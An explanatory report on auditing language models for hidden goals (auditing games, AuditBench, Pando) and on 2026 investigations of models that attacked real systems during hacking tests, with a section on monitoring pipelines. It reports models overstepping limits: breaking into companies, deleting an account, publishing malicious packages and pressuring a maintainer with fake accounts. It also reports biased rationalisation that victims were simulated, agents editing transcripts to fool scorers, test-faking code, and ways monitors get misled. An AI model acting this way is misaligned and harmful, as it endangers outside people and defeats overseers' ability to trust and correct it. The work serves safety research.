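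This made two black-box methods ineffective. One has the model write the user's next message, because it may not have learned to keep secrets in that role. The other has it complete a text about why "the assistant" behaves strangely. In the original experiment, 1.2% of samples from the first method and 11.4% from the second mentioned the errors, but in the replication almost none did.

One feature from a publicly available SAE was still informative, although nobody had trained that SAE on the synthetic documents. It was active both when the model read those documents and when it exploited an error, for example by needlessly quoting a country's population or recommending a film. But in the original Llama, it responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms, so an auditor would have learned little from its usual label. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues don't know whether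 the feature would have helped a blind team.

### Automated auditors

AI agents can replay an auditing game from scratch as often as researchers like, whereas people can play it only once because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes an agent that solved the original game in 13% of runs. It often fixed on an early hypothesis and stopped looking for others. When researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. They had used the same game while developing the agent, so it may do worse on unfamiliar models.

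Interpretability tools and semantic search were key to these successes. But agents failed when the SAE's own training text didn't include the documents about reward models, which again suggested that SAEs were helping auditors search the training data.

In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reran the game without that help. They trained an SAE and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on generic text. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it did not know about the original experiment. The auditor won only if its report established that the target knew the errors in reward models were a documented phenomenon.

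Anthropic reports that auditors with the NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the target's training data. Without the NLA, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and read the NLA's descriptions of the answer, some of which presented the behaviour as an example of known biases in reward models. The SAE had features for individual errors, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

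The NLA helped auditors see what the odd behaviours had in common, which distinguishes a goal from a list of quirks, but it didn't significantly increase the number of behaviours they found. The verbalizer began as a copy of the target, so it also contained information about the invented study. Signs of chocolate might have been enough for it to generate text about the study, even if the target was not processing anything about reward models at that moment. This hardly matters to an auditor who only wants to discover the hidden goal, but the experiments that suppressed features give better evidence of why the model wrote a particular answer.

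Even with the NLA, about six out of seven audits failed. If ten independent audits each had a 12% to 15% chance of success, at least one report would be correct 72% to 80% of the time, but the developer would still have to recognise it among the wrong ones. The success rates depend on the grader, a Claude model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed its instructions to give credit for evidence from the audited model's internals, and adjusted them until its grades agreed with those of two researchers on 22 reports.

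When auditors could search only the pre-training data, which contained the synthetic documents, searching worked well and the NLA added nothing. They were less successful when they could search data from every stage of training. They expected the problem to come from the later stages and spent most of their time looking there.

None of these results shows how often an auditor would wrongly flag a harmless model, because every target had a hidden goal. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models for comparison. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of the harmless ones. This is encouraging, but the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal themselves, and five models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

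### AuditBench: 56 models and 13 sets of tools

A tool that works on one planted goal may not work on others. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, which gave 56 models. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in most conversations. Others, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in particular situations. One behaviour is very close to that of the coding model with the faulty April test. When the model can't solve a programming problem, it writes code that returns the results the tests expect and presents this as a complete solution.

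The researchers planted half of the models' behaviours with transcripts, using 3,000 conversations that demonstrated each behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. For each of the other behaviours, they used 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which a model called PRISM-4 had behaved that way. During the audits, every target's instructions identified it as PRISM-4 but did not mention the behaviour.

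Many of the models confessed their hidden goals when asked. To prevent this, the researchers used an automated interrogator to collect confessions and a language model to rewrite them without the revealing parts. They then trained each model in one of two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) taught the model to imitate the rewritten answers. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and produced models that confessed less often.

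The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target and give it instructions, and in 12 of the 13 conditions it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and a language model judged whether any of them was right. This standard is generous, since an audit could succeed even if nine guesses were wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of each model in each condition.

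With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The three best tools were black-box methods that put the target in an unusual situation: continuing plain text without any chat format, writing the user's next message, or continuing an answer the agent had started. These methods hardly changed the success rate when the agent had to write the inputs itself (34.5% to 35.0%). When a second language model generated many varied inputs and returned all the results, success rose to 58.0% for plain text, 53.2% for user messages and 51.6% for started answers.

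There were five white-box tools: an SAE, the logit lens, activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations) and two kinds of steering. Whether they helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

| Method of planting the behaviour | Training against confession | Average change in success with a white-box tool, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | from 40.2% to 46.9% |
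| Documents | KTO | down 3.5 points |
| Transcripts | SFT | almost none (about 34% with or without) |
| Transcripts | KTO | down 3.8 points |

These averages combine tools of very different quality. One kind of steering, meant to make the target more honest, reduced success to 22.3% across all 56 models. On the models in the first row, it did 11 points worse than chat alone, so the other four tools averaged about 51% there. Activation oracles and the other kind of steering were the strongest, while the SAE and the logit lens helped little overall.

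The success of the best black-box tools also depended on how the target was trained. Having the target continue a plain text revealed the behaviour in 86.6% of audits of models trained with documents and SFT. This is unsurprising, because those models had learned about their behaviour from plain text. On the most difficult targets, which were trained with transcripts and KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

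Individual tools could still make a large difference. One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which the model expressed only when discussing specific legislation. The agent found this behaviour in one of 16 audits of the model trained on documents and SFT when it had only chat, and in eight of 16 when it had the SAE, because features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about policy. It found the behaviour in 14 of 16 audits with activation oracles and in 15 of 16 with each of two black-box tools. No white-box tool helped with a model that gave purely positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent could then test how the model treated them.

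### When an auditor has the evidence and misses the answer

Some tools produced useful evidence when the researchers examined their output directly, but didn't make the agent more successful. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and describe three causes.

One problem was that the agent didn't use its tools enough. It never tried making the target continue plain text in two-thirds of the audits where it could. When it could write the start of the target's answers, it often chose words that the target would probably have written anyway, which did not push the target towards revealing anything.

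Tools could also mislead the agent. Steering targets towards honesty made them confess to faults they didn't have, which the agent then spent its time investigating. Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated tester that puts models in high-stakes scenarios, could mislead agents too. Agents that read the summaries asked the target about a third as many questions of their own. They identified the behaviour in 41 of 64 audits of the four models that deferred too much to users, compared with 17 for agents with chat alone. But they identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 audits of the four models that had it, compared with 60 for agents with chat alone.

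An agent may see relevant evidence and fail to form the right hypothesis, which is the most important cause of failure for a check on goals. In the model that writes code to match the tests, the SAE had a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding, and never tested whether the model was writing programs just to return the expected results. The agent didn't have to form its hypothesis from the feature's label alone, since it could have given the model an impossible problem. But any model that solves programming problems might have such a feature, so the label isn't evidence for the proxy goal over the intended one.

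Part of the gap may be due to the auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was a small model. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help using tools. However, a better auditor would not help if the tools' output didn't contain the relevant information.

### Pando and models that give false explanations

Audits like these can also make a white-box tool look more useful than it is. Suppose auditors with an SAE identify a planted rule more often than auditors without one. If the model would have explained the rule to anyone who asked the right question, the SAE may have helped only by leading auditors to that question. Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder, and designed Pando to control for it.

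Researchers trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions by a planted rule. In one scenario, the model is given ten attributes of a car, such as its colour and horsepower, and decides whether to buy it. The rule is a small decision tree that uses one to four of these attributes. For example, a model with a two-attribute rule might check whether the car is red, then compare its horsepower with one threshold if it is and another if it isn't.

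The models differed in what they had learned to say about their decisions. A third gave the true reasons. Another third were trained only on the decisions, so any reasons they gave were mostly empty or made up. The remaining third confidently gave a false rule based on attributes that the real rule never used. In a scenario about breaking safety policy, such a model might base its decision on whether anyone is logging its actions, but claim that it depended on which tools were available.

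For each model, an agent based on GPT-5.1 saw ten inputs with the model's decisions and, in most conditions, one additional kind of information about the same ten inputs. It wrote down what it thought the rule was, and GPT-4.1 applied this rule to 90 new inputs. The score is how often the result matched the model's actual decision:

| Information in addition to the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
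|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the model's explanations were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When the explanations were missing or false, gradients and relevance patching raised accuracy by about 3 to 5 points, and the other tools did not reliably help.

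Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what any tool can add. If an auditor already has the model's decisions and its explanation, then:

best accuracy with the tool − best accuracy without it ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the amount of new information, measured in nats, that the tool's output gives about the model's next decision. If the explanation already reveals the whole rule, I is 0 and no tool can help. If I is 0.02, a tool can improve accuracy by at most 10 points. The limit applies to an ideal auditor, so a real one might still benefit from a tool that restates known information more clearly.

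To find out why most tools failed, the researchers measured how much of the variation in each tool's importance scores was explained by which attribute was being scored, and how much more was explained by whether the planted rule used that attribute. For the logit lens, the choice of attribute explained 47% of the variation, and the rule added only 2 percentage points. For relevance patching, the figures were 3% and 56 points. The logit lens scores therefore mostly reflected what the prompt was about, while the relevance patching scores reflected what affected the decision. This difference between information that a model encodes and information that it uses had already caused problems for probes of BERT.

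Relevance patching helped more than the gain in accuracy suggests, because predicting decisions also required the agent to work out numerical thresholds, which is hard from ten examples. For models that gave no explanation, relevance patching raised the agent's score for identifying the attributes in the rule from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100. When the agent had only three example decisions, relevance patching improved its accuracy by about 10 points for models that gave no explanation or a false one.

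However, a simple program did nearly as well without looking inside the model. It took a majority vote among many decision trees that fitted the ten decisions, and scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions. The program had an advantage because it was built to use decision trees, which was the correct form for the rule. An auditor of a real model wouldn't know the rule's form, but the comparison shows how much a good assumption about it can help.

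Poor presentation probably does not fully explain the weakness of the other tools. Zhong and colleagues had an AI research agent spend about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the auditor, many of them using SAE features and attention patterns. The best version was only 1 to 2 points more accurate than relevance patching alone, and the agent found no new source of information. Still, Pando uses a small model, and a rule about ten labelled attributes is much simpler than a goal. Identifying a model's aim requires finding what determines its decisions, but that is not enough, because a model could use the same attributes to pursue different aims.

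### Are planted goals easier to find?

All of these audits use goals that researchers planted, usually by fine-tuning a finished model on a narrow set of examples. Minder and colleagues' results suggested that such training leaves readable traces that ordinary training might not. *AuditBench* acknowledges that this may make its models unrealistically easy to audit. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours would also help with naturally occurring ones.

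Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting matters. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in discussions of military subjects. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that the versions showed it about equally often. Otherwise, a tool might appear to work better on one version just because that version's quirk was stronger.

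In the most realistic version, the quirk came from a model's ordinary training. OLMo 2, an open model with 1 billion parameters, has public training data, so the researchers could alter part of its preference-training data and rerun that stage. They also made a second generation of models by training a different type of model, without the quirk, on conversations written by a model that had it.

Activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens all gave very different results for versions that behaved alike. No planting method consistently produced the quirks that were easiest to detect, because the ranking changed with the quirk, the tool and the type of model. But quirks from the altered ordinary training were often harder to detect, and those in the second generation were generally much harder. This supports the suspicion that earlier studies made interpretability look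 too easy. The models were very small and their quirks harmless, so the size of the effect may differ for a hidden goal in a large model.

Planting a behaviour can also damage a model, which may make some tools look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found that a set of Pando models kept 86% of the original Gemma's score for chat quality but only 47% of its score for how natural its reasoning looked. Retraining 80 of them on the same rules with DPO repaired much of the damage, and the logit lens improved most on the models that recovered the most general ability. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the logit lens's poor result on Pando may be partly due to damage to the models.

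Wang, Bau and Wallace built new models to answer medical questions and mixed ordinary conversations into the training data, the usual remedy for narrow training. This made the models' reasoning look less natural, because they picked up the style of the added text. With one source of conversations, 11.1% of the models' written reasoning used bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model. An auditor could notice such a habit without learning anything about how a normally trained model hides a goal.

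Sometimes a model barely shows the behaviour planted in it. *AuditBench* reports that all 56 Llama models showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. But *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter check to 13 of the smaller Qwen models released with them. Only seven showed the behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than an unmodified Qwen. If an auditor finds nothing in one of the other six, that may be weak evidence about how well the auditor's tools work.

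Wang, Bau and Wallace gave Llama 3.1 8B one of three medical biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor examined 163 versions. All three white-box tools helped it discover the race bias, but steering made it worse at discovering the age bias. Among models with the race bias, the Jacobian lens revealed more about the bias in those that had kept more of their medical knowledge. Among models with the gender bias, it revealed less in those that had kept more of their chat quality. A more realistic model can therefore be easier or harder to audit, so a tool's success rate on planted goals can't simply be adjusted up or down to predict its success rate on natural ones.

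## Use on released models in incident investigations and monitoring

In the audits described so far, the researchers could check an auditor's answer because they had planted the goal. In the summer of 2026, investigators had to explain misbehaviour that nobody had planted, after models that Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) were testing for hacking skill attacked real people and companies.

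Anthropic's and AISI's tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a fictional company's computers to retrieve secret data. The intended goal is to get the data without harming anyone outside the exercise. While the exercise is sealed off, a model that would do anything to get the data can behave in the same way. The two goals lead to different behaviour only once the model can reach real systems. Even then, a model with the intended goal may do harm if it wrongly believes those systems are part of the exercise, so the investigators needed to know what the models had believed about them.

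### Four attacks during Anthropic's tests

Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left them connected. Anthropic found four incidents, involving seven runs:

| Model | What it did | What it wrote about its targets |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, then used a password or key leaked by one of the 15 machines that installed it to enter a security company's database | The internet was a simulation |
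| Internal research model | Lost its assigned target, then broke into an unrelated company's system | The internet was a sealed replica, and nearby machines were targets for other contestants |
| Opus 4.7 | Mistook a real company for the fictional one, downloaded its users' data and deleted an account | The company was real but part of the exercise |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Cut off its own target by accident, failed to abort the task, then took over a third party's machine | The machines belonged to the exercise |

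Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). At the time, it concluded that Claude had apparently attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. In its fuller assessment, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and accepted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

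### Did Mythos 5 believe its own account?

Mythos 5 correctly identified the company in its exercise as fictional, but it kept describing its surroundings as simulated after it reached the real internet. Anthropic therefore tested whether the model could distinguish a real system from a simulated one. Fresh copies of the model, shown each result from the run without context, took 79% of the results as evidence of a real system. In its reasoning during the run, the model clearly drew that conclusion for only about 1% of its actions.

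The researchers then replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing the package, adding evidence that the internet was real. This raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. Yet it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays with or without the evidence. If its belief in a simulation had allowed the attack, weakening that belief should have made attacks rarer. Only a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of replays.

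Another experiment suggests that the model was partly continuing what it had started. It stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of the exercise's limits was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. A fixed aim of getting the data regardless of the limits would not explain why a recent reminder worked so well.

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) and a tool called the template lens, or T-lens, to investigate what Mythos 5 represented internally while it was writing that the internet was simulated. The T-lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word in a large collection of text. A strong resemblance to the average for "perhaps" could indicate uncertainty even if the model writes something confident.

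In sentences that called the environment simulated, words such as "perhaps" and "probably" had raised T-lens scores at 11.6% of the tokens, compared with 8.2% in a matched control, although the model had written no such words there. In 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the model's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated, the NLA's descriptions indicated that something was real. In one case, the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page of the payment company Stripe, while the NLA described a real Stripe page.

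These readings could indicate hidden doubt, but they are ambiguous. In the Stripe example, "a real Stripe page" may mean only that the page looked genuine, which it did. The verbalizer could also have identified the page from the activation and added the word "real" itself. The T-lens result does have a control, but the difference is small.

The researchers also looked for rationalisation, which means making up reasons for a decision already taken. They took 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 had called its actions harmless and its environment simulated, and had the NLA describe each one five times. An answer counted if at least three of the five sets of descriptions mentioned rationalisation at ten or more tokens. Only 103 answers (4%) met this threshold. Some descriptions referred to "building a justification for continuing", but these may only describe the text, because the model was writing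 an argument for continuing.

Anthropic calls the internal readings inconclusive on their own and only "weakly suggestive" that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. That assessment seems about right. The replays are better evidence that the stated belief did not control the attack, while the readings give some reason to doubt that the model fully held that belief.

### A model that stopped, and one that thought it had permission

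The results for the internal research model were different. It used about 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet was real before wrongly concluding that it wasn't. It later recognised the name of a real company and stopped attacking it. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. But it always backed off when the researchers started its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never when they started it with a statement that the internet was simulated. So this model's stated belief did affect its actions. The researchers also replayed earlier parts of the run with a legitimate way to give up the task. The model took it in every replay that began when its original target went down, but in only 40% of those that began later, when it was considering whether the internet was real. This is some evidence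 that the model wasn't trying to get the data no matter what, though the later replays weaken it.

The NLA consistently indicated rationalisation at one point in the run, after the model had established that its internet access was real. Elsewhere in the model's reasoning, the internal readings gave no sign of a hidden belief that the environment was real. The researchers also asked the model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 responses it said it would not, but in 210 of those 225 it carried on with its task. Descriptions of ten of the 210 met the standard for rationalisation, while the researchers found no reliable signal in responses where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. This comparison is useful, but it doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that the NLA was only paraphrasing the text, because a model that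 stops gives no argument for continuing that could be described as rationalisation.

For Opus 4.7, questions and replays explained most of the behaviour. When asked at various points, the model said 89% of the time that the company was real, and 75% of the time that it had permission to access the company's system. In replays without changes, it acted against the real system about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference. A notice on the system forbidding access reduced the rate to about 23%, and the remaining activity was mostly limited to reading data. A firmer note from the user reduced the rate to zero. The model recklessly assumed that it had permission, but it apparently didn't attack systems that it knew were off limits.

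Anthropic's researchers still trust written reasoning and answers to questions more than replays or internal readings, because they have more experience interpreting the first two. Although written reasoning misled them in July, they could check it against the model's actions. There is no such direct check for an NLA's description of a belief.

### The attack on a software maintainer

UK AISI intentionally gave Mythos 5 internet access. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under permissive conditions, with some safety filters switched off, to learn what they can do. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

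In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. The attack caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", which again raised the question of whether it believed they were simulated.

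Järviniemi and colleagues investigated this for AISI using replays, direct questions and the model's full written reasoning. On long tasks, a program periodically replaces the earlier transcript with a summary so that the model can keep working. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person and that the model was on the real internet. With about four pieces added, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

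Järviniemi and colleagues also examined Mythos 5's arguments that the maintainer was simulated. The model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions for the AI assistant Claude. But a human programmer who used Claude would have the same file. The researchers identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary carelessness should sometimes have produced errors in the other direction, so this is good evidence of biased reasoning. The other models they tested also made such errors, but less often.

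The researchers suggest that Mythos 5's safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. A question can make a model consider something it had not considered while working. Activations from the attack might show whether the model already represented the maintainer as a real person. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, points out that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. He lists Anthropic's own assessment of the AISI incident among those his interpretability team has worked on.

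### The Hugging Face break-in

The published investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face relied on text. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the evidence available to the evaluation group METR and its partner Redwood Research during six days at OpenAI consisted of about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning and the message board the agents had used to communicate. The words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" do not appear in METR's 91-page report.

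In its August 2026 report, METR still concluded that the agents' main goal seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. This closely resembles the proxy goal of the coding model that works out what its tests will check. But the agents had researched ways to alter their own transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. According to Henry, METR found successful alterations, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out better ones it had missed.

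Researchers can recompute a model's activations after an incident if they have the same model and an unaltered transcript to run through it. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. Henry argues that the model seemed unreadable because nobody had examined its internals, though he accepts that the tools for such long and complicated episodes are immature. Given how tentative Anthropic's readings were, internal evidence might not have settled the agents' motive, but it would have been harder for the agents to tamper with than their transcripts.

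Preventing the attack might not have required evidence from the model's internals. OpenAI reported that its monitor of written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

### Monitoring while a model works

Monitoring is easier than investigation because it only has to detect that something is wrong, and people can work out the motive later. Monitoring from activations usually means running probes as the model processes or writes text. The monitor raises an alarm if a probe's score at one token, or its average over many tokens, passes a threshold.

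In a model the size of GPT-3, a linear probe on one layer takes only 12,288 multiplications per token, one for each number in the activation. The model takes roughly 175 billion, and a second model of the same size would take about as many again to read the text. NLAs use far more compute than probes, so they are better suited to examining transcripts already flagged by a monitor that uses less compute.

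OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system of this kind for the company's internal use of its models. Activation probes are the first layer, followed by a language model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates further, an automated investigation, and finally a response by people. Lindsey reports that tools for translating activations into text are becoming the basis of monitors in everyday use at Anthropic.

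Some monitors can also block an action immediately. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop users from carrying out cyberattacks with its released models. These classifiers were off during the security tests, but when Anthropic tested them on the three incidents it studied in depth, they would have stopped each one within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. When the researchers used probes to score only the models' actions, more than 40% of turns in each transcript raised an alarm, many of them before the model had reached the public internet. The classifiers detect hacking whether or not the target is legitimate, so they could have prevented the harm without revealing anything about the models' aims. They also raise too many alarms to use in security tests, where hacking is the task.

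Monitors that read text have a different weakness because they depend on what the model writes. One of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the reasoning in the transcripts led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. But removing the reasoning is not a general solution, because the monitor caught the internal research model only when that model wrote about the harm it had caused.

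A probe can't be persuaded by an argument as a language model can, but it reads activations, which encode what the model is writing, including any claim that its targets are fake. A probe trained to detect harm to real people might therefore miss it if the model represented those people as simulated. Similar rationalisations could also affect Goodfire's probe for reward hacking, which is meant to detect cheating rather than dangerous topics.

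Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company monitors a million transcripts, 0.1% of which contain serious misbehaviour. Its probe catches 90% of the bad transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

| | Transcripts | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 1,000 | 900 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,890 |

Only about 8% of the alarms are correct. Checking them all at five minutes each would take a person more than 900 hours. To make half of the alarms correct without missing more bad transcripts, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.09%.

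This is why companies use several stages. A language model can review the 10,890 flagged transcripts for about 1% of the cost of reading all one million, if they are of average length. If it also caught 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would pass on 810 real cases and about 100 false alarms. This assumes that the second stage is as accurate on transcripts the probe flagged as on others, but the flagged ones are probably the hardest. The second stage can also dismiss correct alarms. If Anthropic's text monitor had been reviewing alarms from a probe, Mythos 5's reasoning might have led it to dismiss them. No later stage can recover the 100 bad transcripts that the probe missed.

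Anthropic's search for incidents shows how far harmless transcripts can outnumber real incidents. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe. The first stage searched text rather than activations, but a probe would face the same imbalance.

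Optimising a model against a monitor can make the monitor unreliable. More generally, UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

### From full explanations to near-term safety

Two of the largest interpretability teams have changed their priorities towards this kind of work. Both had aimed to reverse-engineer whole neural networks.

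*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith, Nanda and six colleagues, announced the Google DeepMind team's change of approach in December 2025. The team now works on problems that matter directly for making advanced AI safe, picks those where its skills give it an advantage, and measures progress by experiment. One reason, in a passage that Henry quotes, was that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models acting as agents and reasoning at length. The team's disappointing results with sparse autoencoders had already pointed in this direction. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda also gave a positive example, Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered a practical question about a particular model without explaining the whole network.

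Anthropic's team followed a year later. It now focuses on research likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, particularly on detecting misbehaviour that models don't write about and finding its causes. Lindsey argues that recent incidents have created a need for this work, and that text is a less dependable source because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The team also changed its focus because a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has proved practical. Lindsey accepts that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The Mythos 5 assessment supports that view, since Anthropic's best tools gave only weak evidence about a model it had built, in an incident it already knew about.

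An NLA can describe a model as expecting a grader, but only causal evidence can show whether that expectation affected the answer. When Opus 4.6 ignored its rigged tool, for example, researchers used an attribution graph to check where the model's number had come from. Near-term tools may keep needing such checks, and a better understanding of how models compute would make the checks easier and more complete. This is part of the case for continuing the long-term work.

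Choosing methods by how well they perform on today's problems is also risky, because a method could do well for reasons that don't carry over to new ones. Similarly, BERT did well on a test without following the arguments in it. Olah originally argued for reverse-engineering because it might reveal problems nobody had thought to test for, and success on known problems is weak evidence that a method can do this. Recent findings that neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed also suggest that detailed explanations may be more achievable than they looked in 2025.

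Researchers can work for years on a method with no measurable task before discovering that it doesn't help. DeepMind found such a problem quickly by comparing sparse autoencoders with simple probes. Anthropic still does basic research, and Lindsey lists the science of how models think and generalise among its current directions. So the disagreement is mostly about how much effort each kind of work should get, which depends on how long behaviour and written reasoning will keep giving investigators a starting point, as they did in each of the 2026 incidents.
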